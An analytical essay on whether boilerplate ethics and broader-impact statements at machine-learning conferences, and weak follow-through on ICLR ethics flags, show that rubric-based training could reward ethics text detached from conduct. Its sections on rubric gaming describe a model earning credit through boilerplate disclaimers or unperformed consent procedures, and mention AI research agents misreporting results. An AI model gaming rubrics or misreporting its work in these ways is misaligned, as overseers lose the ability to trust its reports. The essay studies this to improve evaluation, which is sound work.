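# Boilerplate ethics and broader-impact statements as evidence of rubric gaming

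## What are ethics statements, and what is rubric gaming?

An ethics statement is a short text in which researchers address the ethics of their work, such as how it might affect other people, whether the people they studied agreed to take part, and who paid for it. Medical journals have long asked for these statements, and machine learning adopted them later. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers much as journals do. In 2020, one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began to require a passage on the social consequences of every submitted paper.

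A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or program uses to score a piece of writing. Developers use rubric scores to train language models. Rubric gaming occurs when a model comes to score higher without getting better at what the rubric was meant to measure. If researchers who had to write ethics statements often wrote boilerplate, a model rewarded for writing about ethics might learn to do the same, regardless of how it then acts.

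### An empty statement and a specific one

Suppose a team has built a program that uses a phone recording of a person's cough to estimate whether they have tuberculosis. Here are two invented impact statements for the project.

> Our work advances machine learning for health. Like any powerful technology, it may have positive and negative effects on society. We encourage practitioners to consider fairness and privacy and to use the method responsibly.

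> We recorded 4,100 coughs in two city clinics. Fewer than one in twenty came from a child, so we expect the program to miss more cases in children. A clinic that used it to decide who gets a laboratory test would send some sick children home untreated. A recording can also identify the speaker, so we are releasing the program but keeping the recordings private.

Boilerplate here means wording that could move to another paper unchanged because nothing in it depends on the work described, regardless of its length or sincerity. The opening statement is an example, since it would fit a paper on chest X-rays or hospital scheduling. The statement about children and clinics isn't boilerplate because it would be wrong in any other paper.

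Boilerplate can be true, and sometimes a paper needs nothing more. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, required an impact statement in 2026 and supplied a ready-made one, which authors could copy verbatim if their work had only the familiar consequences of advancing the field. It says that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That may be true of a theorem about convergence rates. The organisers warned that the statement would be visible to everyone if a reviewer later flagged the submission for ethics review.

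A detailed statement can still be false. When the team says that it is keeping the recordings private, it is making a claim about its conduct. Conduct means what a researcher or system did, as opposed to what it wrote, and includes the data it took, the consent it obtained, and the safeguards it applied. If a team member later uploads the recordings, the statement is just as specific, but there is now a gap between statement and conduct, because the team said or implied one thing and did another. Vague wording can also create this gap. A team that encourages others to consider privacy implies that it has considered privacy itself, so there is a gap if it has not.

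### Prediction, report and checklist

Researchers write three kinds of ethics text, and they go wrong in different ways.

A broader-impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the work's possible social consequences, good and bad, and it consists mostly of predictions. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, distinguish "narrow" impacts, which arise from the research process itself, from "broad" ones, which include whatever later users do with the result. An institutional review board, the committee that usually has to approve research on human subjects before it begins, deals with the narrow kind. The author of an impact statement has to cover the broad kind as well, after the project is finished. Nobody can check these predictions on the day of submission, and Prunkl and colleagues point out that even social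 scientists and ethicists who specialise in them find them hard to make. An author who commits to nothing therefore runs little risk of being contradicted, and bad impact statements are typically empty.

An ethics declaration is a journal's required statement of fact about conduct, such as ethics approval, consent, competing interests or data sharing. Here a formula is no fault. "The hospital's ethics committee approved the study and all participants gave written consent" could stand in ten thousand papers, and should, provided that it is true in each. Someone can find out. In ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to seek approval from an independent review body and to be ready to produce the documents when editors ask for them. A bad declaration is a false one. (A true one does not quite settle the matter either: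 under the same guidance, editors may still judge that the conduct was inappropriate although a board approved it.)

NeurIPS dropped the separate impact section after a single year and replaced it with a checklist that authors answered with yes, no or "not applicable". In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they had framed most questions in terms of transparency, for example whether authors had described the limitations of their work. They told authors that "yes" was generally preferable to "no", but that "no" was not a ground for rejection. Justifying an answer was optional in 2021. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) report that by 2024 each of the 15 answers needed a justification.

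The 2024 list includes questions about the authors' conduct and questions about what the paper contains. One of the first kind is whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the conference's Code of Ethics. The next question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. The empty cough statement mentions both, so answering yes would be fairly honest. Another question is whether the paper describes the risks to participants and whether a review board gave its approval. Read literally, this question also allows a yes for a paper that openly states it had no approval. So a checklist answer can be false, like a bad declaration, or it can be true and still reflect almost no ethical work.

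### How a model learns from a rubric

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can do the scoring when there is an answer key, as in much of mathematics. Open-ended work has no such key, so researchers use rubrics instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model in training, called the policy, receives a request and writes several answers. A second language model, called the grader, judge or verifier, reads each answer alongside the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. A program combines those marks into a weighted score between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the policy to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of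 requests.

Training shifts the policy's behaviour towards whatever preceded a high score, without any explanation of what consent is for. "Gaming" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a deliberate plan, which the definition doesn't require.

The score in this procedure is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want but cannot measure directly at every step. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy rises and the quality does not, though they define it more precisely in different ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grader's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and a bias term, which includes preferences for long answers or answers that assert their own quality. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026)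 defines hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training grader's preferences. It tests for this by scoring the same answers with a stronger grader from another model family and checking whether the gap between the two scores grows during training. A constant gap does not count, because it may only mean that one grader is more lenient. Rubric gaming is the form of reward hacking that raises a rubric score without improving what the rubric was written to measure.

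Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish grader errors from weaknesses in the criterion itself, which matters for ethics text. For the criterion "explains how participants will give consent", a policy might write only that the study will follow all applicable guidelines. A careless grader might give credit for this, but a better grader would not. If the policy instead writes out a full consent procedure that nobody ever carries out, the grader is correct to give credit, because the response does contain the explanation. The weakness is then in the criterion, which is presence-based, meaning that a response meets it by including a given kind of content, whatever the quality or truth of that content.

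A stronger grader reading the same statement would give it the same credit. The comparison in *Rubric Dropout* would then register no drift, because both graders would agree and neither could see the conduct itself. Comparing two graders can show that one is gullible, but finding out that a statement is untrue requires a record of what happened.

### Why a research system might get an ethics rubric

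Some AI systems now carry out research themselves, from choosing a question to writing the manuscript. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these "AI scientists", notes that a finished manuscript can hide a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes autonomous agents that conduct studies with human participants from end to end, and calls for clear guidelines on how to divide responsibility between the system and the researchers behind it. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), another survey, argues that for such agents to behave ethically, developers must build normative constraints and values directly into them, and that continuous audit trails and oversight are also needed.

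A developer who wanted to follow that advice could use the training method in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which applies rubric scores to research plans. One of the paper's prompts gives the model the rubric and instructs it to address every aspect without mentioning the items. The same prompt forbids the model to praise its own plan or claim that it has run experiments, presumably because it would otherwise sometimes do both.

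The developer would also have ready-made criteria, because codes of ethics for human researchers are already written as lists of duties. The Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the region's minimum hourly rate and to put studies with human participants through their institution's review process, or an equivalent if there is none. Under the code, researchers who build a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not, and those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards.

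A duty like these is easy to turn into a rubric item, but the item tests what the plan says rather than whether the duty is carried out. For example, "Pay at least the minimum rate" becomes "The plan states that participants will receive at least the minimum rate." A grader with access to the plan but not the payroll can check only whether the plan includes that statement.

### The argument under test

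The worry about rewarding such sentences rests on an analogy with human authors. As numbered steps, it runs:

1. When a conference or journal required a statement, many people supplied a formula.
2. The formula often did not go with changed conduct.
3. Training on a rubric selects text in a relevantly similar way.
4. So rewarding stated ethical reasoning can train compliant-sounding text detached from conduct.

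Evidence for the formula in premise 1 comes from collections of ethics statements. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) gathered the statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020 and measured their length, their most common words and how many authors opted out. These counts are only indirect evidence for the premise, because length doesn't show whether a statement is specific or boilerplate. A more direct test would be to search for the same sentences across papers, or to ask readers to guess which of several papers a statement came from. The reason for the formula also matters, because an author who copies a sentence that the organisers supplied is doing something the organisers allowed. Prunkl and colleagues warned early on that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate.

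Premise 2 needs evidence from outside the statement. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced papers that were flagged for ethics concerns at the International Conference on Learning Representations, did not appear there and resurfaced later. They sorted the new versions by whether the authors had changed the methods or procedures at issue or mainly the wording. This method is a much more direct measure of conduct than a word count, although the authors wrote these texts in response to a reviewer's objection, not as impact statements. For journal declarations, an investigator can check the claim against an ethics committee's records, or request data from authors who promised to share it and see whether they send it. Unchanged conduct is ambiguous evidence, because some researchers were already doing what the reviewer wanted.

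Premise 3 can be tested by checking whether a grader credits an empty or invented statement, and whether a policy writes more of them as training proceeds. Goldberg and colleagues ran the first kind of test on checklist answers, using AI to rewrite the justifications. Mahmoud and colleagues studied training on medical and science questions, and remark that a policy can satisfy safety items by appending boilerplate disclaimers, though none of their rubrics was for an ethics statement. The premise requires only a fairly modest similarity between people and policies, which is that in both settings a text is accepted because a reader approves of it, and the reader cannot see the conduct it describes. People and policies differ in other ways. A researcher has a reputation to lose and submits a paper a handful of times, while a policy makes many thousands of attempts. The premise fails if differences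 like these change which texts are selected.

Step 4 claims only that such training *can* have this result, so one clear case would establish it. Repeated failures to find a case would make the claim unimportant but wouldn't refute it. The direct test is to reward a model for ethical reasoning, put it where it can act, and record both what it writes and what it does. Its conduct might improve along with its text, stay the same, or get worse, and only improvement would count against the claim. The result wouldn't depend on what conference authors wrote in 2020, so the human record matters most where nobody has yet run the experiment.

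## What did machine-learning authors write when asked about the impact of their work?

NeurIPS required an impact section in 2020, when it received more than 9,000 papers. The section did not count towards the eight-page limit, so authors had room to write at length. But NeurIPS also officially allowed them to write very little, so a short or formulaic statement is not necessarily a sign of evasion.

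### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

NeurIPS (2020), in its answers to authors' common questions, allowed people to write that a discussion of impact was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. It supplied a sentence for theorists: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Other authors got an outline in which they could name a potential positive impact, complete the phrase "may have some negative consequences because", and finish with what might happen if the system failed. The organisers therefore wrote the first formula themselves, and an author whose 2020 statement lists one benefit, one harm and one possible malfunction may simply have been following the outline.

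Authors faced almost no penalty for a poor statement. NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact section. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) required reviewers to say whether the authors had addressed impact adequately, and they could answer yes, no or only partially. But that question came after the overall score on the review form, and the guidelines defined the score as an assessment of the paper's contributions. Reviewers answered a separate question about whether the work itself raised ethical concerns, but they had to keep that answer out of their rating too and leave the full assessment to specialists.

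### Could an ethical objection sink a paper?

Published accounts disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that it could not do so until 2021. Prunkl and colleagues report that ethics advisers examined 13 papers in 2020 and that NeurIPS rejected four of them.

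In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2020) quotes at length the account that the program chairs gave after selecting the papers. The chairs rejected no paper for lacking a statement, although about 9% of submissions lacked one. They did act on objections to the work itself, sending 13 papers that had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers and then rejecting four "because of ethical considerations". *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computational complexity blog, reproduces the same passage and adds that an outsider cannot tell which criteria the chairs applied to the four.

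This settles the disagreement in favour of Prunkl and colleagues. Only technically strong papers reached the ethics reviewers, so it is hard to see what else could have decided those four cases. The NeurIPS call for papers also allowed rejection on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the computer scientist Michael Littman said that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers to be accepted. Liu and colleagues probably confused two similar rules. NeurIPS would not reject a paper for its impact section, but it could reject one for the ethics of the work. The chairs used this power less in 2021, when Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported a single rejection on ethical grounds in the main programme in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*.

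The wording of a statement did matter for a few papers. The chairs conditionally accepted seven of the 13, and some of those authors had to rewrite the impact section thoroughly to explain risks and safeguards more clearly. Others had to change the research, for example by removing a problematic dataset. For the other 9,000 or so submissions, a careful statement had no known advantage over a careless one.

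Hullman pointed out that authors might even face a small penalty for candour. A reviewer who would have missed an ethical problem could learn of it from an honest impact statement and flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers could then recommend against it. NeurIPS would have kept its promise, because it would be rejecting the paper for the work and not for the impact statement, but the author would have been safer saying nothing. The chairs' figures do not show whether this ever happened.

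### What the 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst and colleagues studied the final versions of accepted papers. The chairs had allowed submissions without a statement but required one in the final version, so some authors presumably wrote theirs when they already knew that their paper had been accepted.

The mean length of the statements was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable". The sample statement that NeurIPS had pointed authors to was only a little longer than the mean, at 191 words.

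To find out how many authors had declined to write an impact statement, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anything over 60 words was an attempt at one, and read the 361 shorter responses by hand. They classed 185 of these, or 10% of all papers, as opt-outs. They found 74 cases ambiguous. One author wrote only that the method "brings risk", for instance, and others wrote that no statement was needed but then named real applications. They counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. Counting none or all of them would have made the rate about 7% or 11%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on these judgements.

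The opt-out rate depends much more on the field. The table shows the two subject areas with the highest rates and the two with the lowest.

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

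Authors who opted out mostly did so where the rules invited them to, which suggests that they were responding to the nature of their work and not just avoiding a chore. The 75% of theorists who wrote something anyway are harder to explain. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign that most authors used the opportunity to reflect, but it could equally be padding. A mathematician who proves a bound and then writes a hundred words about society may have had no more to say than a colleague who wrote "not applicable", which is arguably the better answer.

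Ashurst and colleagues also tested whether authors emphasized the positive. They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to list synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and counted how often words from each list appeared. The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. It also contained 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation", a larger relative difference. Most authors did mention downsides, since four statements in five contained at least one negative word, but only 37% contained a synonym of "limitation".

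Authors may have emphasized benefits because they confused the requirement with an older one from research funders, who also ask for "broader impacts" and generally want to hear about benefits. Ashurst and colleagues also found authors who misjudged the task in other ways. Some covered only effects on their own technical field, some considered only the immediate future, and some wrote about whether others could reproduce their results.

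Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements from the same conference and sorted them by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment, 10% interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its output), and 6% effects on jobs and workers. Nanayakkara and colleagues also observed that some authors left out negative impacts, some declared that there were none, and some mentioned them only briefly.

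The recurrence of the same few topics is neither surprising nor damning, since bias and privacy are real problems for many systems. Ashurst and colleagues also see a use in knowing which risks the field recognises and which it neglects. The important question is whether authors said anything about these topics that depended on their own work. Hullman, who took part in this research, recalls in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) that many of the texts were "fairly vacuous statements" which mentioned buzzwords such as privacy or fairness without engaging with existing research. This is the most direct verdict on boilerplate from anyone who had studied the statements closely, but it is an impression given in a blog post, and she gives no figure.

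### Do length and word counts measure boilerplate?

Word counts do not distinguish specific statements from empty ones well, as the two invented statements about the program that listens for tuberculosis in a cough show. The empty one contains the words "positive", "negative", "fairness" and "privacy", so a word count would record it as balanced and as covering two recognised themes. The specific one describes sick children going home untreated and a recording that identifies the speaker, but it contains none of these words and no obvious synonym for them. It is 65 words long, which is less than half the median for 2020 and just over the length above which Ashurst and colleagues assumed that an author had made an attempt.

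Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling the word counts a "crude proxy". They give the example of an author who says a method could be used in healthcare, clearly meaning it as a benefit, without using any positive word. Their outline of the average statement still indicates how much people wrote and whether they leaned towards positive or negative impacts.

Length also varies for reasons that have little to do with ethics. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States, against 135 in papers with Chinese affiliations. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to the ethics of technology may differ, but they also mention the more obvious explanation that NeurIPS papers have to be in English.

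The paper that introduced GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, is at the other end of the scale. Its impact statement is 4,337 words long and discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of its authors worked mainly on that analysis, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. The statement alone raises the average for the 35 papers on natural language processing from 223 words to 340, so averages for small groups can be misleading. It is also good evidence that compulsory statements are not always formulaic. The team could have satisfied the rule with a paragraph but did substantial work instead, although a team that assigned specialists to the task would perhaps have published much of it without the rule.

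### How authors went about it

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers directly in an anonymous online survey, which they shared through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. They received 50 responses, about three quarters of them from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. A footnote discloses that the survey did not go before an institutional review board. Such a small group of volunteers cannot represent the people who wrote 9,000 papers, and people with strong feelings either way were probably the most likely to reply.

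The vast majority of those who had written a statement spent less than two hours on it. Ashurst and colleagues, citing the same survey, report that just under half spent less than one hour. About 84% wrote it without help from outside the group of co-authors, and nearly half found it unchallenging. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost nine in ten found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that their own statement met the requirement.

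In the free-text answers, one respondent expected the statements "to become pro forma with time", because authors would be able to consult earlier papers for inspiration. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Yet 92% said that examples would have helped them most in preparing a statement. That is a reasonable request from people facing an unfamiliar task, but access to examples is also what the first respondent thought would make the statements formulaic.

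Some supporters of the requirement told Abuhamad and Rheault that the thinking it prompted was the most valuable part, and one wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research." If they are right, the published statements are a poor guide to the requirement's benefit, since a researcher might think hard for an afternoon and then write three bland sentences. We can't tell from the survey how often this happened.

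Two hours may also be enough time to write a paragraph. The low figures could reflect indifference, but they could also mean that respondents had nothing to say or didn't know how to begin. Several felt unqualified, and an older case that Prunkl and colleagues describe suggests that this was more than an excuse. A British funding council required nanoscientists who applied for grants to list the environmental, health, societal and ethical risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor hazards, such as those of working in a laboratory. In interviews afterwards, these applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

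The nanoscientists had a grant at stake and were writing before the project began, when a risk could still change the plan. NeurIPS authors had neither reason to make an effort, because their work was finished and reviewers would not penalize them for what they wrote. It is therefore not very surprising that most of them did not examine the impact of their work in depth.

### What happened when the statement became optional

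The checklist that replaced the impact section in 2021 included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could omit the discussion without risking rejection, and if they included it, it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS had added a page to make room, but authors could fill it with something else. Dropping the separate section was defensible. Prunkl and colleagues note that UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, dropped its own "Pathways to Impact" requirement because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project proposal instead of treating it separately.

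Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and extracted the text that followed. It found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, 90% of authors had written some kind of statement, by the count of Ashurst and colleagues.

The simplest explanation for the fall is that most people in 2020 had written an impact statement because they had to. The two figures are not fully comparable, though. In 2021 the question covered only negative impacts, and the discussion took up space that authors might want for results. A search for set phrases can also miss a discussion that a human reader would find. Liu and colleagues checked for this by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers that their program had passed over, and found no discussion of societal impact. That is reassuring, but with a sample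 of 12, the program could still have missed discussions in around a fifth of the rest.

The median voluntary statement in the body of a paper was 113 words long, compared with 136 in 2020 by the same researchers' figures, even though authors who didn't care could now opt out. The page limit may account for the difference.

Liu and colleagues then coded the content of 231 randomly sampled statements. In 14%, the harm came from malicious users, who might make deepfakes, spread fake news or spy on people. In 18%, it came from someone applying the method outside the conditions it was designed for. Another 7.8% contained the claim that theoretical work has no societal impact, which was close to the organisers' own wording in 2020. Although NeurIPS was now asking about harms, 36% discussed benefits, usually alongside harms but sometimes instead of them. Two papers claimed that the benefits would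 outweigh the harms.

Liu and colleagues interpret much of this as authors denying that they had any control over the consequences. That is sometimes unfair, since a paper's main danger may lie in what other people do with it. But their examples show how a statement can be relevant and still nearly empty. One team had developed a way of verifying neural networks, which means checking mathematically how they behave. It wrote that verification exposes flaws, which helps people make networks more robust but also helps an adversary exploit them. This is correct, and although it would not fit a paper on medical imaging, it would fit almost any other paper on verification. Whether it counts as boilerplate depends on how many other papers a sentence must fit to qualify, and a search for duplicates across the conference could easily miss it.

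Another team, working on removing noise from images, warned that its method might fail if the noise did not follow the assumed distribution. That warning is specific to the work, so it isn't boilerplate. But it mentions nobody who would be harmed, and it could have appeared in a section on technical limitations. If impact statements were scored only on how specific their wording was, it would get full marks.

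The NeurIPS guidelines encouraged authors to discuss mitigation, meaning steps to prevent or reduce harm, for any negative impact they had identified. Of the 231 statements, 26 (11%) proposed a mitigation and 5 (2.2%) reported that the authors had implemented one. If the sample is representative, fewer than 1% of all accepted papers had an impact statement that reported a safeguard already in place.

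These numbers are among the most useful in this literature because they separate naming a problem from acting on it. However, they count only what the papers reported, so they miss safeguards that went unmentioned and include reported ones that may not have worked. Many papers also needed no safeguard, because their authors had identified no harm that they could have reduced. The figures support the claim that authors named risks far more often than they reported acting on them. They cannot show that the authors were careless, or that writing the statement changed what any of them did.

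### A sentence to copy

ICML moved in the opposite direction from NeurIPS. By early 2024 it required an impact statement in every submission, outside the page limit, and supplied ready-made sentences for authors with little to say. The clause in which the author declines to highlight any particular consequence is nearly the same in the 2024 version Hullman quotes as in ICML's 2026 instructions.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many authors have used the official text. The count would be easy to make, since the text is boilerplate by any definition and a simple search would find every verbatim copy. To learn whether authors were using it to avoid discussing consequences, somebody would also have to read the papers and judge how many had consequences that deserved a mention.

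An author who uses the ICML text affirms that the work has many potential consequences and that none needs highlighting, which implies having thought about them. If the author has not, the official wording is slightly misleading. The "not applicable" that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 avoids this problem, because an author who writes it openly declines to discuss the matter. Hullman found the ICML text "slightly amusing" because it was roughly what she would expect authors to believe anyway, that their work is tremendously important for society in ways they have no space to discuss.

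### Would citations help?

Hullman proposed moving the discussion of impact into the related-work section, where authors would cite existing criticism of their kind of technology and add their own thoughts only where the critics had left something out. She argued that researchers already know how to find and summarise literature, whereas few are trained to predict social effects. They also understand what happens when they fail to cite a relevant paper, but they didn't know how reviewers judged impact statements. Because many authors draft the related-work section early, some might discover a problem in time to change course, though she was less convinced that this would make much difference.

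Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes that authors are unusually well placed to see the harms of their own work before anyone uses it. Hullman agreed that they know the technical details better than most critics. But she thought it contradictory to say that the consequences are hard to see and need careful reflection, and also to expect people who have never considered them to describe them well.

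A commenter on her post predicted that the change would make matters worse. Authors would rush to find a critical paper at the deadline, whether or not a good one existed, and then copy the same references from one another year after year. Critics would compete to write the standard citation for each popular technique, and better work that came later would go unread. On this view, adding citations to empty statements would distort the literature as well as waste time.

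The same commenter asked what evidence there was that impact statements had done anything except pad out papers, and proposed exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement to see, a year later, whether the exempt papers' effects looked any less ethical. A year is probably too short for most research to have visible effects on society, and people would disagree about how to score them. But the experiment would compare authors who had to write a statement with authors who did not, which none of the studies of the statements themselves can do. Hullman replied that she was not an advocate of the requirement and doubted that it was useful in its present form, but had accepted that it was probably here to stay and wanted to make it slightly less painful. She added that her own idea could also be tested by experiment, by comparing statements written as part of related work with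 statements written as a separate section.

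## Did ethics review change the research or only the text?

An ethics flag records a specific objection, which researchers can act on if their paper is rejected, before they submit it elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues compared flagged ICLR papers with their later versions and found that most authors had left the research as it was.

### From 47,893 submissions to 446

ICLR suits this kind of study because it publishes every submission with its reviews, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and searched the reviews for a ticked ethics-flag box. They found 2,498 flagged submissions. Their 2021 data did not include flags, but the yearly count rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

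Finding the same projects later was harder because authors often change the title, abstract or even the list of co-authors. The team searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of each title along with surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed the 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and kept 446 as resubmissions, about a quarter of the 1,857.

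For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and assigned one of five codes.

| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1% |

A change was "mainly rhetorical" if the authors revised their claims, stated limitations or discussion of harms but left the technical work at issue alone. Procedures include consent, oversight and access to the data. Methods include the data themselves, the models and the experimental design. In the 76 cases where procedures or methods changed, authors, for example, removed identifiers, added safety evaluations, or introduced consent or review by an institutional board.

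### What the 83% contains

Nishi and colleagues add the first two rows together and report that in 83% of cases, authors either left the concern unaddressed or revised the paper without changing the methods or procedures at issue. These are different kinds of behaviour. In the 217 papers that left the concern unaddressed, the authors may have been negligent or may have disagreed with the reviewer. Authors offered new text in place of a change to the research only in the other 153, which make up 34% of all resubmissions and two thirds of the 229 in which authors visibly responded to the concern.

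Some of the 217 flagged papers may have had nothing to fix, because a single reviewer can flag a paper by ticking a box, and reviewers do so for many reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that only one reviewer had raised the flag on 97% of the papers flagged at NeurIPS 2021. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. In an experiment that year, two independent committees assessed the same 882 submissions. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three.

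Ethics reviewers often found no problem in the papers flagged for them. At NeurIPS 2021, in about 35% of cases where two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both said it raised no ethical issue. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports no apparent issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main programme. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024), written for a reviewing system that serves several language technology conferences, lists flagging a paper without justification as the most common fault. Many other reviewers had flagged a paper only because it lacked the optional ethics section.

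If 35% of the flags on the 446 papers were mistaken, the rate at NeurIPS 2021, then 290 papers had a real concern. If all the mistaken flags were also among the 217 papers with no change, the assumption most favorable to the authors, then authors changed the research in 26% of those 290 papers and mainly the wording in 53%. Mistaken flags could therefore explain much of the inaction, but changes to the research would still be uncommon.

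Many of these authors may also have received very little ethics review. According to ICLR's account of its 2023 process, the chairs reviewed 190 flagged papers, and at least 20 received detailed discussion in the ethics committee. The chairs gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Nishi and colleagues studied papers that were not accepted, which were the most likely to have missed this stage. Some of their authors perhaps had only a ticked box and a sentence from one reviewer to go on, so the results are better evidence about flags than about full ethics review.

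### Who is missing from the 446

Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which is the largest change a flag could cause. Their search also ranked candidates by how closely the title, authors and abstract matched the original, so it was more likely to miss a project that its authors had thoroughly redesigned. Both problems make the 17% an underestimate of how often authors changed course.

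At NeurIPS 2021, authors withdrew 29% of submissions flagged for ethics review, compared with 20% of all submissions. The flags may have prompted some of these withdrawals, but the flagged papers may also have been weaker, since the conference accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% of all papers.

Most of the untraced papers were probably not abandoned, though. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a search, made years later, for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. It found 680 (54%), 427 of them at other venues and most of the rest only as preprints. But nearly half of the flagged ICLR papers date from 2026, so their authors had at most a year to release a new version. Those who did had the least time to redo experiments, so a count in 2030 might find more substantial changes.

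The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. People revise rejected papers whether or not anyone has raised an ethical concern. In *How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (2020), a small survey, 16 participants said they submitted rejected work to a lower-ranked venue, and 13 said they improved it, in some cases by adding a user study. Some of the 76 teams that changed their research would presumably have done so anyway.

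Inertia may also explain why few authors changed their methods. By the time a reviewer objects, authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments, and they may be just as slow to redo them when the objection is technical. Coding the same 446 pairs for responses to technical criticism would help test this. If authors changed their methods in 17% of those cases too, the finding would reflect a general reluctance to redo finished research, and we would learn little about ethics from it.

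The coding required judgement. Four members of the team did it and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often two coders agreed. They also had only the manuscripts to go by. If a new version of a paper mentions consent for the first time, the researchers who wrote it may have only just asked the participants, or they may have asked them years ago and failed to say so. Nishi and colleagues describe six of the 25 cases they examined more closely as "pre-existing practices", which suggests that late reporting does happen. A few of the 76 changes in research could therefore be changes in reporting.

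### Promises made while the reviewer was watching

For those 25 cases, the team read the complete review history, including the authors' written rebuttals to reviewers, who can still raise their scores at that stage. Authors often answered the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to lost leverage, because the original reviewers have no further say over a paper once it is rejected, and a new panel may never learn of the objection.

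This part of the study looks most like text written for a reward, but it also has the least data. Nishi and colleagues chose the 25 cases to cover different outcomes (11 with apparent changes in the research, six with pre-existing practices and eight with no apparent change), so the cases are not a representative sample. They also do not count how many cases contained a concession that later disappeared.

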